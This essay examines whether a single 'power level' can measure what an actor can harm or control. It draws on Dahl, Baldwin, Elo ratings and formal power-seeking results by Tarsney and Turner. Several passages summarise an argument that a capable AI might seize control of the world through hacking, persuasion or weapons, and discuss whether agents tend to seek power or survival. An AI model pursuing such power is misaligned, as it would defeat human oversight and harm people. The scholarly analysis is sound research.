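# Is "power level" a useful measure of what an actor can harm or control?

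## What it means to give an actor a power level

A power level is a single quantity of power that someone assigns to an actor to compare it with any other actor, for any purpose. The actor may be a person, a company, a government, an armed group or an AI system. People use power levels, usually without defining them, when they rank the great powers or ask whether a technology company has become more powerful than the governments that regulate it. Political scientists and philosophers mostly use "power" in a narrower sense.

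The idea also appears in arguments about AI. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an article in AISafety.info's introductory series on AI safety, describes how the behaviour of an AI that would gain by controlling the world might depend on its strength. A weak AI might simply obey humans, one "roughly at our power level" might make deals or trade with them, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. In support, the article argues that humans would defeat the world's chimpanzees, even if the chimpanzees banded together and equalled humans in number, because humans are smarter, where "smarter" covers every trait that helps in making effective decisions. It then lists what a superintelligent AI could do in a takeover attempt, such as building wealth, persuading people, hacking into computers and developing new weapons.

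The passage about obeying, trading and seizing control contains three assumptions:

1. Power is one quantity. The AI has some amount of it, humanity has some amount of it, and the AI's amount is smaller, about the same or larger.
2. The quantity can be compared across fields. Money, persuasion, hacking and weapons all count towards one total, which one can set against the total of an actor with quite different strengths.
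3. The larger quantity wins. Given a wide enough gap, the stronger actor gets its way, whatever the dispute is about.

A power level is a function L that gives every actor a number. For any actors A and B, either L(A) is larger, L(B) is larger, or the two are equal. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. Each actor has the same number in every setting, whether a war, a trade negotiation or an election. The assumption that the larger quantity wins adds a forecast to this ranking, which is that A will probably prevail over B if L(A) is well above L(B). A ranking can exist without such a forecast. For example, states can be ranked by land area, but land area rarely determines which one wins a dispute.

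AISafety.info's account of an AI moving from obeying to trading to seizing control requires some way to rank the AI as weaker than, equal to or stronger than humanity as a whole. The phrase "power level" provides that ranking, although the site assigns no numbers and its list of routes to power could be read as a list of separate abilities.

### Dahl's definition

Baldwin observes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that discussions of power in political science still commonly begin with Robert Dahl's work. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise have done. If a man stands on a street corner and commands all the drivers to keep to the right-hand side of the road, and they do, nobody thinks he has any power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A police officer who sends the traffic left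 or right at a junction does have power over the drivers, because most of them would otherwise have gone straight ahead.

On this account, power is a relation between actors, not a possession, so the statement "A has power" is incomplete. Baldwin argues in *Power Analysis and World Politics* that one must say, or at least imply, who is influencing whom with respect to what. His *Power and International Relations* quotes the political scientist Jack Nagel, who noted that, grammatically, "X has power" sounds sensible, while "X causes" is nonsense until one adds what X causes.

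Dahl gives the example of a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays the same. If Dahl threatens to fail him in the course unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred.

The case has five parts, and it pays to keep them apart. The base of Dahl's power is his right to fail Jones. A base consists of power resources, the things an actor can use to affect results, such as money, troops, information or, here, a teacher's authority over grades. The means is the threat, the act that puts the base to use. The scope is the behaviour that the threat can affect: reading that book during those holidays, and nothing else in Jones's life. The domain is the set of people or organisations the actor can affect, in this case Jones alone. The amount is how far the threat changes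 the probability that Jones reads the book. (The labels vary from writer to writer. Baldwin uses "scope" and "domain" in these senses; Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, uses them the other way round; and Dahl lists "domain" beside "base" and counts the people affected under a separate heading.)

Dahl called a power base inert because it does nothing until someone exploits it. Kitchen makes the same point with a bottle of whiskey, which can cause drunkenness only if someone drinks from it, and then the effect depends on the drinker and the company. So a list of an actor's resources is at best evidence of what the actor could do with them.

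For the amount of power Dahl gave a formula:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability of the response if the actor performs the act in question, and p₂ is its probability if the actor does not. When Dahl threatens Jones, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, so M = 0.98. When he asks politely, both probabilities are 0.01, so M = 0 and he has no power over Jones's reading by that means. Changing only the means, with the same teacher, student and book, therefore raises the amount of power from zero to nearly the maximum.

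M runs from 1, where the act always produces a response that would never have occurred without it, to −1, where the act always prevents a response that would otherwise have been certain. Dahl illustrates negative values with a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday morning, but who always goes swimming if his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. The father has a large effect on what his son does, but not the effect he wanted. M doesn't depend on what the actor intends, and whoever measures it chooses which response counts as positive.

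Two further conditions guard against mistaking coincidence for power. The two actors must be connected, and the attempt must come before the response. Dahl describes a company president whose top officials comply immediately with every announcement. Investigation shows that the head of the sales department had proposed each new policy to the president beforehand, so someone who looked only at the announcements and the compliance would attribute the power to the wrong person.

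The formula can also rank any number of actors, provided they seek comparable responses from comparable people by comparable means. Suppose the chance that at least two-thirds of the Democratic senators will support a president's proposals on federal aid to education is 0.6. Nothing Dahl does will change that chance, but if Lyndon Johnson, then the majority leader, uses all his skill to support the proposals, it may rise to 0.8. Johnson's M is 0.2 and Dahl's is zero, so Johnson has more power over those senators on that question.

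Ranking actors by power is harder with real data. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence over Senate decisions between 1946 and 1954. They had no records of what each senator had done before a vote, so they had to use the votes themselves. Dahl saw that a senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way would rank highest. He called this the problem of the chameleon, and it can affect any measure that scores actors by how often they end up on the winning side.

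### Power to act, power over others, and harm

Dahl confined himself to power over people, partly to keep the subject manageable, and this leaves out much of what people mean by power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) distinguishes power-over (getting someone else to do what you want) from power-to (the ability to do or bring about something). Dahl and the sociologist Max Weber wrote about power-over. Thomas Hobbes wrote about power-to, defining a person's power as the present means to some future good.

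*Three Notions of Power*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, gives a good example of power-to. During a smallpox epidemic in England in 1774, the dairy farmer Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a milder disease that protects against smallpox. He had little authority and didn't need any to do this. Louis XV of France, who had great authority and wealth, died of smallpox the same year.

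Philosophers disagree about how power-over and power-to are related. Some treat power-over as one kind of power-to, the ability to impose one's will on others. Others think the two are too different for one theory to cover both. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2021) takes an agent's power to bring about outcomes as the basic notion. He argues that writers who reduce all social power to power over others have confused power over others with the power to get a result despite resistance. A power level has to cover all of these kinds of power. The argument in AISafety.info's article draws on both humans' power over chimpanzees and the power to invent new technology.

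The distinction between the capacity to harm and the capacity to control outcomes matters more for judging how dangerous an actor is. The capacity to harm is the ability to cause serious damage, whether or not the damage serves an aim. The capacity to control outcomes is the ability to bring about a chosen result and keep it in place against opposition. Suppose that Jones does not mind failing and leaves the book unread. Dahl, his teacher, can still fail him. The teacher's M may be close to 1 for the result "Jones fails the course", but it is zero for "Jones reads the book". Baldwin describes the same situation among states, where A may be unable to make B comply but still able to punish B for refusing. He and some other scholars would count that as a kind of power too, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats it as evidence that A can get what A wants.

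The abilities to harm and to control are connected, since attempts to control often rest on a threat of harm. But a threat works only while the victim still hopes to avoid the harm. Once Dahl has failed Jones, he can no longer use that threat, and the holidays are over. A threat's effect also depends on how much the victim minds the harm. Baldwin remarks, for example, that threats do not work very well on masochists.

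Harm also differs from control in that it needs no purpose. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) considers a man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is robbed by someone who saw it. The man helped cause the robbery, since it would not have happened if he had kept the wallet in his pocket. But he exercised no power in causing it, because for Abizadeh an agent exercises power only when it in some sense favours the outcome. Baldwin reads a similar requirement into Dahl's definition, because "getting" someone to do something ordinarily implies a purpose, and he notes that Dahl included the actor's preferences in a later version, from 1976. On such a view, an actor that did enormous damage by accident would have shown no power by doing it. Anyone worried about the damage will still want to count it, and so needs a separate term for it.

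Control also has to last, and Dahl's formula leaves out time because M records only whether a response occurs. Jones need only finish the book once, but someone who wants to control a border or a government has to keep getting the result for years while others try to undo it.

### Why people want one number

The wish for a single figure is mostly a sensible wish to save labour. A full account of power in Dahl's terms needs a separate entry for every pair of actors and every matter on which one might try to move the other. Harold and Margaret Sprout, two scholars of international politics whom Baldwin quotes, estimated that assessing every state's capabilities in every imaginable contingency would involve millions of combinations. They proposed studying only the likelier contingencies. Adding everything up into one figure is quicker still, and people have long done it. In the eighteenth century,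 by Baldwin's account, writers thought they could measure a state's power by its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies.

Kitchen strongly criticizes composite scores of national power, but he grants that officials need some assessment of power for short-term policy and long-term planning. Officials who believe their country is in a competition will want to know who is winning. A ranking of countries shows this in a form the public can follow, and politicians find it useful for telling a story of rise or decline.

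In some settings, a single number describes power fairly well, and *Three Notions of Power* gives two examples. Many animals, including humans, form a consistent dominance order, so if Carol backs down to Bob and Bob backs down to Alice, Carol can be expected to back down to Alice. Where many people trade many goods, each person's bargaining power is roughly a sum of money, because everything on offer has a price. The post does not extend this to the general ability to get what one wants. Jesty's knowledge of cowpox was very useful against smallpox but would not have helped against old age.

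Large differences in power level often predict who will win, even when we can't predict how. AISafety.info gives the example of playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. An ordinary player can be confident of losing without being able to foresee Carlsen's winning moves (anyone who reliably could would play as well as he does). This is an advantage over methods that require working out the whole chain of events before making a forecast. AISafety.info adds that the space of strategies must be large and complex enough for the better player to find surprising moves.

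In chess, both players also want the same thing and play on the same board under the same rules. Dahl would not have objected to ranking actors under conditions like these. He denied only that there was a valid way to combine scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability into a single scale.

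## Combining different kinds of power into one number

Dahl illustrated the difficulty by comparing his power over students, as a professor, with that of the New Haven police. He could almost certainly get each of ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, when they would rather have left town. The police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from staying past the legal time limit. Dahl thought that nobody could say whether he or the police department had more power without first deciding to treat the two relationships as comparable.

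The professor changes the probability of compliance more than the police do, because nearly all of his students comply and only about half of the drivers do. The police probably affect more people. The actions they influence, sitting an examination and moving a car, have nothing in common. Combining these differences into one number would require an exchange rate, such as how many moved cars equal one student sitting an examination, and the concept of power doesn't supply one.

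Two of the three components, scope and the number of people affected, are hard to measure even on their own. Dahl imagines that he can get his son to take a bath every evening and to brush his teeth, while a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. Whether Dahl's two responses give him a larger scope than the neighbour's one depends on what one wants to find out. Counting people has the same problem, because someone who could sway 49 undergraduates on federal aid to education would have less power than someone who could sway 49 senators. Only the change in probability avoids this problem, so Dahl could easily rank Lyndon Johnson above himself when both sought the same votes.

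So Dahl could rank actors only within a comparison that a researcher had already judged sensible. He criticized a study of a large Southern city on these grounds. Its author had asked local leaders which ten people from a list of forty they would choose to decide on a community project, and inferred from the answers that a small group at the top ran the city. But the question did not distinguish between local taxes, schools and efforts to attract industry, so the answers were consistent with either the same few people leading on everything or different people leading on different matters.

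In the study of 34 US senators, Dahl and his colleagues ranked the senators separately on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy. They compared the senators two at a time. Senator George, for example, counted as more powerful than Senator Knowland if the Senate was more likely to pass a measure that George favoured and Knowland opposed than one that Knowland favoured and George opposed. The two rankings look very different. Of the twelve senators in the top group on tax, only three were also in the top group on foreign policy, and six were in the bottom group. Senator Magnuson tied for first place on foreign policy but was in the bottom group on tax, while Senator Millikin came second on tax but was in the bottom group on foreign policy.

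Anyone who wanted a single list of the most powerful senators would have had to decide how many tax bills one foreign-policy bill is worth. Even the three who ranked high on both issues may not all have belonged there, because of the problem of the chameleon. Dahl pointed out that one of them, Senator Hoey, could have ranked as high as George merely by following George's lead. (Dahl had no evidence that Hoey did this.)

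### Weights and dominance

People who build indices usually decide for themselves how much each kind of power counts. They score each actor on several scales, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results, as the compilers of national power indices and AI benchmark indices do.

Suppose actor A scores 9 out of 10 for military strength and 3 for diplomacy, while actor B scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, A leads 6 to 5.5. With 40% of the weight on military strength and 60% on diplomacy, B leads 5.8 to 5.4. The order switches when the weight on military strength is about 44.4%. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about A and B and still disagree about which is more powerful, because one gives military strength a weight of 45% and the other gives it 44%.

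A score can also include weights that nobody chose. Suppose someone adds a third scale, "international reputation", and every actor scores the same on it as on diplomacy. The scores become (9, 3, 3) and (4, 7, 7), and a plain average now puts B ahead by 6 to 5 because diplomacy is unintentionally counted twice. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in tests of AI systems, where tasks that look different may measure the same skill. It proposes Nash averaging, which takes its weights from the equilibrium of a game played on the test results, so that adding a copy of a task makes no difference. When results on Atari video games were reweighted this way, human players tied with the best AI systems of the time.

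Nash averaging removes the effect of duplicates, but it doesn't measure how much diplomacy matters in the world, because someone still chooses the tasks that go into the calculation.

Some actors can be compared without choosing weights. Actor C scores 10 for military strength and 8 for diplomacy, and ranks above both A and B under any positive weights because it is ahead on each scale. C dominates them, meaning that it is at least as able in every respect that matters and more able in at least one. This resembles the narrowest way Dahl suggested of comparing scopes, which counts one actor's scope as greater than another's only if it contains every response in the other's and at least one more.

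Neither A nor B dominates the other. A ranking based only on dominance puts C above both but leaves A and B unranked, so it is incomplete. Being unranked is different from being equal. If A and B were equal, raising A's military score from 9 to 9.1 would put A ahead. Under the dominance ranking, they would remain unranked because A would still trail B on diplomacy.

Dominance becomes rarer as one counts more abilities. If two actors' abilities were unrelated, and each actor were equally likely to be ahead on any given one, the chance that one actor dominated the other would be one in two for two abilities and one in 512 for ten. Real abilities tend to go together, since a rich state can pay for both an army and a diplomatic service, so dominance is more common in practice than these odds.

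Whether one actor dominates another also depends on which abilities the words "that matters" cover. A chimpanzee climbs trees better than a human does, so if climbing counted, humans would not dominate chimpanzees. AISafety.info's example of an imagined war between the two species is persuasive because climbing would hardly matter in it. Between two governments, or between a government and a company, it is much less obvious which abilities to leave out.

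### How equal averages hide opposite strengths

An average can also hide which tasks an actor is good at. Suppose two actors each attempt three tasks with independent outcomes. A generalist with a 0.4 chance of success at each task has the same average, 0.4, as a specialist with chances of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1.

The generalist succeeds at all three tasks with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%. The specialist does so with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018, or 1.8%, because it nearly always fails at least one of its two weak tasks. But if one success is enough, the specialist does better. The generalist fails at all three tasks with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so it succeeds at least once 78.4% of the time. The specialist fails at all three with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072, so it succeeds at least once 92.8% of the time.

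For any given average, the actor whose chances are all equal always has the highest chance of succeeding at everything and the lowest chance of succeeding at least once.

Someone who wants to govern a country may have to keep the army's loyalty, collect taxes and hold the capital all at once, and failing at any of these may bring the government down. An attacker who wants only to cause serious damage can often choose among several targets and needs to succeed against just one. An actor who is strong in one kind of power and weak in others may therefore be more dangerous than a balanced actor with the same average, but less able to govern.

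Control tends to require success at all of several tasks, and harm at any one of them, but there are many exceptions. A nuclear weapon is a means of harm, yet building one requires success at a long series of steps. Stopping a bill is a form of control, yet a lobbyist may need only one committee to reject it. It is also unrealistic to assume that the tasks are independent. A ruler with a loyal army will find it easier to collect taxes, while an attacker who fails once may alert the guards at every other target. A better calculation would have to include how the tasks depend on one another, which an average leaves out.

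### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Results showing who beats whom cannot always replace scores for separate abilities, because a power level requires a consistent order and real contests do not always produce one.

Ordinary differences in ability can produce a cycle. Suppose A scores (3, 1, 2) in three fields, B scores (2, 3, 1) and C scores (1, 2, 3), and whoever is ahead in more fields wins. A beats B in the first and third fields, B beats C in the first and second, and C beats A in the second and third. All three have the same average, and none is the strongest.

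The best-known way of turning wins and losses into one number is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. It is still widely used, including for comparing language models, according to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026). If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the first beats the second is

1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. Equal ratings give a prediction of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

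Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If they all play each other equally often, each player wins half of its games. Their Elo ratings are then equal, so the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning in every match, even though every match has a clear favourite. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where paper always beats rock but Elo predicts an even contest.

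They also examined a real cycle among three programs that play the board game Go. Two were versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network, and the third was Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, giving the policy version a 59% chance against the value version and the value version a 58% chance against Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each player two more numbers alongside its rating to capture the cyclic part of the results, and this extended system predicted the likely winner in all three pairings.

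They also give an exact condition for one rating per player to be enough to reproduce the results. For every trio of players A, B and C, the odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A must multiply to 1. If A beats B and B beats C at odds of 7 to 3 each, then A must beat C at odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. In the 70% cycle, A beats C only 30% of the time.

A set of results can fail this condition without containing a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) considers an agent A that beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time, while B beats C 52% of the time. The agents can be ranked A, B, C, but the distances between the ranks mean very little, because ratings fitted to the two close contests would give A only a 57% chance of beating C.

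Researchers disagree about how common cycles are. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* reports violations of a consistent order among Go programs and even in human chess, the game for which Elo designed his ratings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes cycles in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, but argues that real-world games are largely transitive, meaning that they have a consistent order, although differences in rating do not add up as Elo's formula requires. If so, a single ranking still works in many competitive games, and a cycle is most likely to matter between rivals of similar strength, not between an amateur and Magnus Carlsen.

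But those are all games, where the rules and the aim stay the same from match to match. The rules and aims of wars and political disputes vary, so the case for a consistent order is weaker there.

### Power as the range of results an actor can bring about

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) starts from the idea that power is the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, and he uses no weights or contests. Each strategy an agent can follow in a given situation leads to a probability distribution over final outcomes, which he calls a lottery. One strategy might lead to outcome X for certain, and another to an even chance of X or Y. The agent's power is the set of lotteries it can choose from.

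This suggests a natural ranking, in which one situation gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every lottery the other does and at least one more. Tarsney calls this inclusion, and it works like dominance, with lotteries in place of scores. For example, an agent has more power if it survives than if it is destroyed. If it is destroyed, it faces a single lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it can (with some idealization) get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others as well.

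He wanted to know whether such a ranking predicts what agents will choose when nobody knows their goals. To represent this ignorance, he assumes very little about the agent's goals. They come from a random process that favours no outcome in advance and can produce any pattern of goals except indifference between all outcomes. The agent then picks whatever gives it the highest expected value.

Inclusion passes this test because anything the agent could get in the less powerful situation, it could also get in the more powerful one. The more powerful situation is therefore never worse for the agent, whatever its goals, and for some goals it is strictly better. This makes a random agent more likely than not to choose the situation with more power. Tarsney proves that the agent will choose more power with probability 1 if the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction,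 as it might when the agent gains a general-purpose resource like money.

Few real choices look like this. As Tarsney acknowledges, most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open, and then neither set of possibilities contains the other. One way to give each situation a number, which might let us rank every pair, is to take every possible event, find the highest probability that the agent's actions could give it, and average these probabilities.

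Tarsney proves that neither this measure nor any other complete ranking can do the job. With four possible outcomes, the proof goes as follows. The agent must choose between two situations:

- In the first, it can rule out any one outcome. The other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
- In the second, it can make any one outcome likelier. That outcome then has a probability of 1/2, and the other three have 1/6 each.

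An agent that values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the power to rule out an outcome over the power to make one likelier. With the first power, it rules out the bad outcome and gets 1 for certain. With the second, it makes a good outcome likelier, but the bad one still happens a sixth of the time, so its expected value is 5/6.

A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. If it can rule out a bad outcome, it gets the good one with probability 1/3. If it can instead make the good outcome more likely, it gets that outcome with probability 1/2. Unlike the previous agent, it therefore prefers the second ability.

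A complete ranking that places the first situation above the second will make a wrong forecast if a random process nearly always produces hard-to-please agents, and the opposite ranking will make a wrong forecast if the process nearly always produces easy-to-please ones. Ranking the two situations as equal also fails, because under each process nearly all of the agents choose one situation over the other. Both processes satisfy the assumptions about ignorance, since neither favours any particular outcome. So any measure of power must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The measure that averages over events fails to predict the choice here, since it gives both situations exactly the same score, about 0.65.

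The reason is that the two agents want different sorts of power. One wants protection against the worst outcome, and the other wants a better chance at the best one. People differ in this way too. A cautious government might value a veto in an international body more than the chance to set the body's agenda, while an ambitious one might have the opposite preference, and neither would be wrong about how much power a veto gives.

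An important exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can produce any lottery over outcomes by choosing at random, so the set of lotteries available to it contains everyone else's. No agent, whatever its goals, would do better in any other situation. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes their value only slightly. The gaps in the ranking therefore matter little if some future AI systems have a good chance of acquiring almost complete control, but they matter a great deal if those systems will operate among many other powerful actors, where pursuing power carries risks and means giving up other things.

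Even this exception concerns what an agent would choose, and it assumes that the agent pursues its goals in the most effective way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many arguments about AI move too quickly from the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue power, which is harder to show.

The ranking also does not predict who would win a fight. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that if any of them suggested a topping, the others would go along with it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, but they can all have it at once only because nobody resists. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, one person has the power to get a topping only if the others lack the power to prevent it.

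### Measures that do give a number

It is perfectly possible to put a number on power, provided one is willing to settle the questions that Tarsney leaves open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity that they write in capitals, POWER. They model the world as a set of states between which an agent can move, and a goal as a rule that gives a reward for being in each state. An agent's POWER in a state is the average, over many possible goals, of the best result it could achieve from there. The formula is

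POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the present state s, and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can obtain starting from s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. E is the average over possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

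Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in a dead end can only stay there, so its reward averages 1/2. An agent that can either stay or move permanently to one other state takes the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, including the current one, the average is 0.9, and with 99 it is 0.99.

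Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on which goals one averages over. If every goal considered rewards the agent for being in the dead end, then the dead end has the most POWER. To show how much this matters, the table gives the average best achievable value for each of Tarsney's two situations under three assumptions about the agent's goals.

| Assumed goals | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
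|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Each row gives a complete ranking, and the three rankings differ. The last row treats every value as equally likely, which is an assumption about what agents want, so it isn't a neutral choice.

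Turner and colleagues deal with this by proving a result that holds for any starting set of goals. They shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, then count how many of the shuffled versions give each of two states more POWER than the other. If one state's options contain a copy of the other's, at least as many versions favor the state with more options. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, similar reasoning shows that most reward rules make it best to stay alive, because a dead player has no further moves and a living one can still reach thousands of end results. But the theorem can't rank two states when neither's options contain a copy of the other's, as in many real choices. POWER also assumes that the agent always plays perfectly, and it compares positions that one agent might occupy. Comparing two rivals would require further assumptions about how each responds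 to the other.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, had a practical purpose. They want AI systems to choose actions that preserve or increase the power of the people around them, and for this a system needs some way to measure it. Their proposal develops an idea from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which was to count the effective number of goals a person can achieve. For each possible goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would reach g if they pursued it, with some discount for delay. The person's power is then

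I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. The unit is the bit. Someone who can be certain of reaching whichever they choose of k different goals has log₂ k bits, so two goals give one bit, four give two bits and eight give three.

A difference that looks small in POWER can look large in bits. Going from nine certain options to 99 raises POWER from 0.9 to 0.99, an increase of 10%. In bits, the same change more than doubles the score, from about 3.2 to about 6.6. The person with 99 options scores higher on both measures, but a claim that one actor is "twice as powerful" as another has no meaning until someone chooses the scale.

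Heitzig and Potham derive much of their formula from explicit principles, such as the rule that adding a goal the person cannot reach should not change their power. Several remaining choices can each alter the result, including which goals to list. A person who can have any of eight flavours of ice cream has three bits of power if each flavour is a separate goal, and none if "have ice cream" is a single goal. They acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others distorts the result, and suggest treating every state in the AI system's model of the world as a possible goal. The result then depends on how detailed someone chooses to make the model.

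The number ζ sets how much reliability matters. A person who can be certain of achieving either of two goals has one bit of power whatever the value of ζ. A person with an even chance at whichever of six goals they pursue has about 1.4 bits if ζ is 1.2 but about 0.6 bits if ζ is 2, so the ranking of the two reverses. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2, partly for symmetry. With that value, a person who faces k equally likely outcomes and can't affect which occurs scores as far below zero as a person with full control over k outcomes scores above it.

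The calculation also requires a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person who chooses less reliably among many options can lose power when more are added, whereas for Tarsney a larger set of options can never mean less power. An AI system built to empower people under Heitzig and Potham's model would therefore offer them many options, but not so many as to overwhelm them.

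Measuring the power of a whole population also requires deciding how to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham do this with another number, ξ (xi), which sets how strongly the measure penalizes inequality. If ξ is 3 and eight people have one bit of power each, taking away one person's bit lowers the total even if the other seven become all-powerful. They intend this because they want to prevent AI systems from leaving anyone without choices. Someone forecasting which of two populations would win a war would have no reason to add up power this way.

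Empowerment, another long-standing measure, leaves out goals altogether. This quantity from information theory is how much an agent's actions can influence future states, measured in bits. A prisoner locked in a cell with ten light switches can produce 1,024 patterns of light, which amounts to ten bits of empowerment, but still can't get out. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an AI assistant that maximized empowerment could give a person broad influence over things no one cares about, rather than a simpler arrangement in which the person could reach every goal they might have.

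They also define a quantity between the two, goal revelation, which measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Goal revelation can be at its maximum even when the person gets nothing they want. If someone rewired a vending machine so that every button delivered the wrong drink, an observer who knew the wiring could still work out from each can which drink the customer had asked for.

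Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then computed all three quantities in randomly generated environments designed to avoid both problems. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

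## How resources become results, and how well one score predicts wars

A measure like POWER starts from what an agent can bring about. People who assess real governments seldom know what a government can bring about, so they usually count what it has, such as soldiers, factories and money, and expect the side with more to get its way, but it often doesn't. In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, Baldwin suggested calling these frequent failures of prediction "the paradox of unrealized power". His examples came from the 1970s, when Israel, a tiny country, had a great deal of influence over American foreign policy and Arab states were defying the United States.

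One explanation for an actor's failure is that it had enough resources but lacked the skill or the will to use them. People said, for example, that the Arabs had tanks but didn't know how to use them, or that the Americans had bombs but were unwilling to drop them. On this view, the failure happened in conversion, the steps by which a resource becomes a result.

The other explanation is that the analyst erred by counting resources suited to a different task. Baldwin compares the actor to a card player who has a great bridge hand but happens to be playing poker. Aces and kings win tricks in bridge, but a poker hand with an ace, a king and nothing else of note loses to a pair of twos. Planes carrying nuclear weapons may help a state deter a nuclear attack, but they did not help the United States in 1968, when North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* and any rescue had to be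 quick. In *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin adds that such planes may be worse than useless if there is no time to replace the nuclear bombs with conventional ones.

Baldwin prefers to blame the analyst, partly because analysts who misjudge a country's power can always avoid admitting it by saying that its leaders were clumsy or timid. He imagines an analyst who counts two-headed goats and smog as sources of power and, when a country with plenty of both loses World War III, concludes that its leaders lacked skill or commitment. He also thinks that focusing on the task leads analysts to consider the opponent as well as the actor.

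These are good reasons for a rule of method, but they don't show that strong actors rarely use their resources badly. An army can be well suited to its task and still have incompetent generals. Baldwin's solution is to make the original estimate account for how likely the actor is to use its resources with competence and commitment. Suppose an army has an 80% chance of taking a city if its generals are good and a 20% chance if they are bad, and each is equally likely. The right forecast is 50%, so an analyst who forecasts 80% and later blames the generals has forecast badly, even if they were right about the army's tanks.

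A defeat also does not prove that the loser was less powerful. Kitchen points out that few people would call the United States of the 1960s less powerful than North Vietnam, although it failed to achieve its goals there. He calls confusing power with its successful use the exercise fallacy, and he recommends treating power as a probability of prevailing. On this view, a single war is weak evidence about whether a measure of power is good, and a fair test needs many wars.

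### Why political resources are not like money

Fungibility is how easily a resource that works for one purpose can serve another. The standard example is money in a market economy, where the same euro will buy a meal, a haircut or a book. Someone who owns an oil field and wants a factory can sell the field and buy the factory. Political resources have no common price or medium of exchange. As Baldwin observes, a government that can deter a nuclear attack has no comparable way to exchange that ability for leadership of the world's poorer countries.

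Some resources are more fungible than others. Baldwin expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to rank high because they help in many situations, and he expects hula hoops to rank low. But he thinks none of them is nearly as fungible in politics as money is in a market.

Some scholars have replied that power becomes more fungible as a state gets more of it. In *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin answers that rich people can buy more than poor people because they have more dollars, not because each dollar is more fungible. He is right about what the word means, but the scholars' point still largely holds in practice. A state with plenty of every resource will often have a suitable one, even if it can't turn one into another, so the distinction may matter little to its rivals.

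A bigger problem for any total is that the same resource can help with one task and hinder another. Baldwin notes that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose. Having nuclear weapons makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. Even in military matters, weapons designed for a surprise first strike can weaken deterrence, because an enemy that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them early.

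An index that adds up resources gives each one a positive weight. If a resource is a handicap for some task, its weight will have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Comparisons by dominance have the same problem, because a state with more of every resource than its rival may still be less able to do that task, unless it can convincingly put the resource aside.

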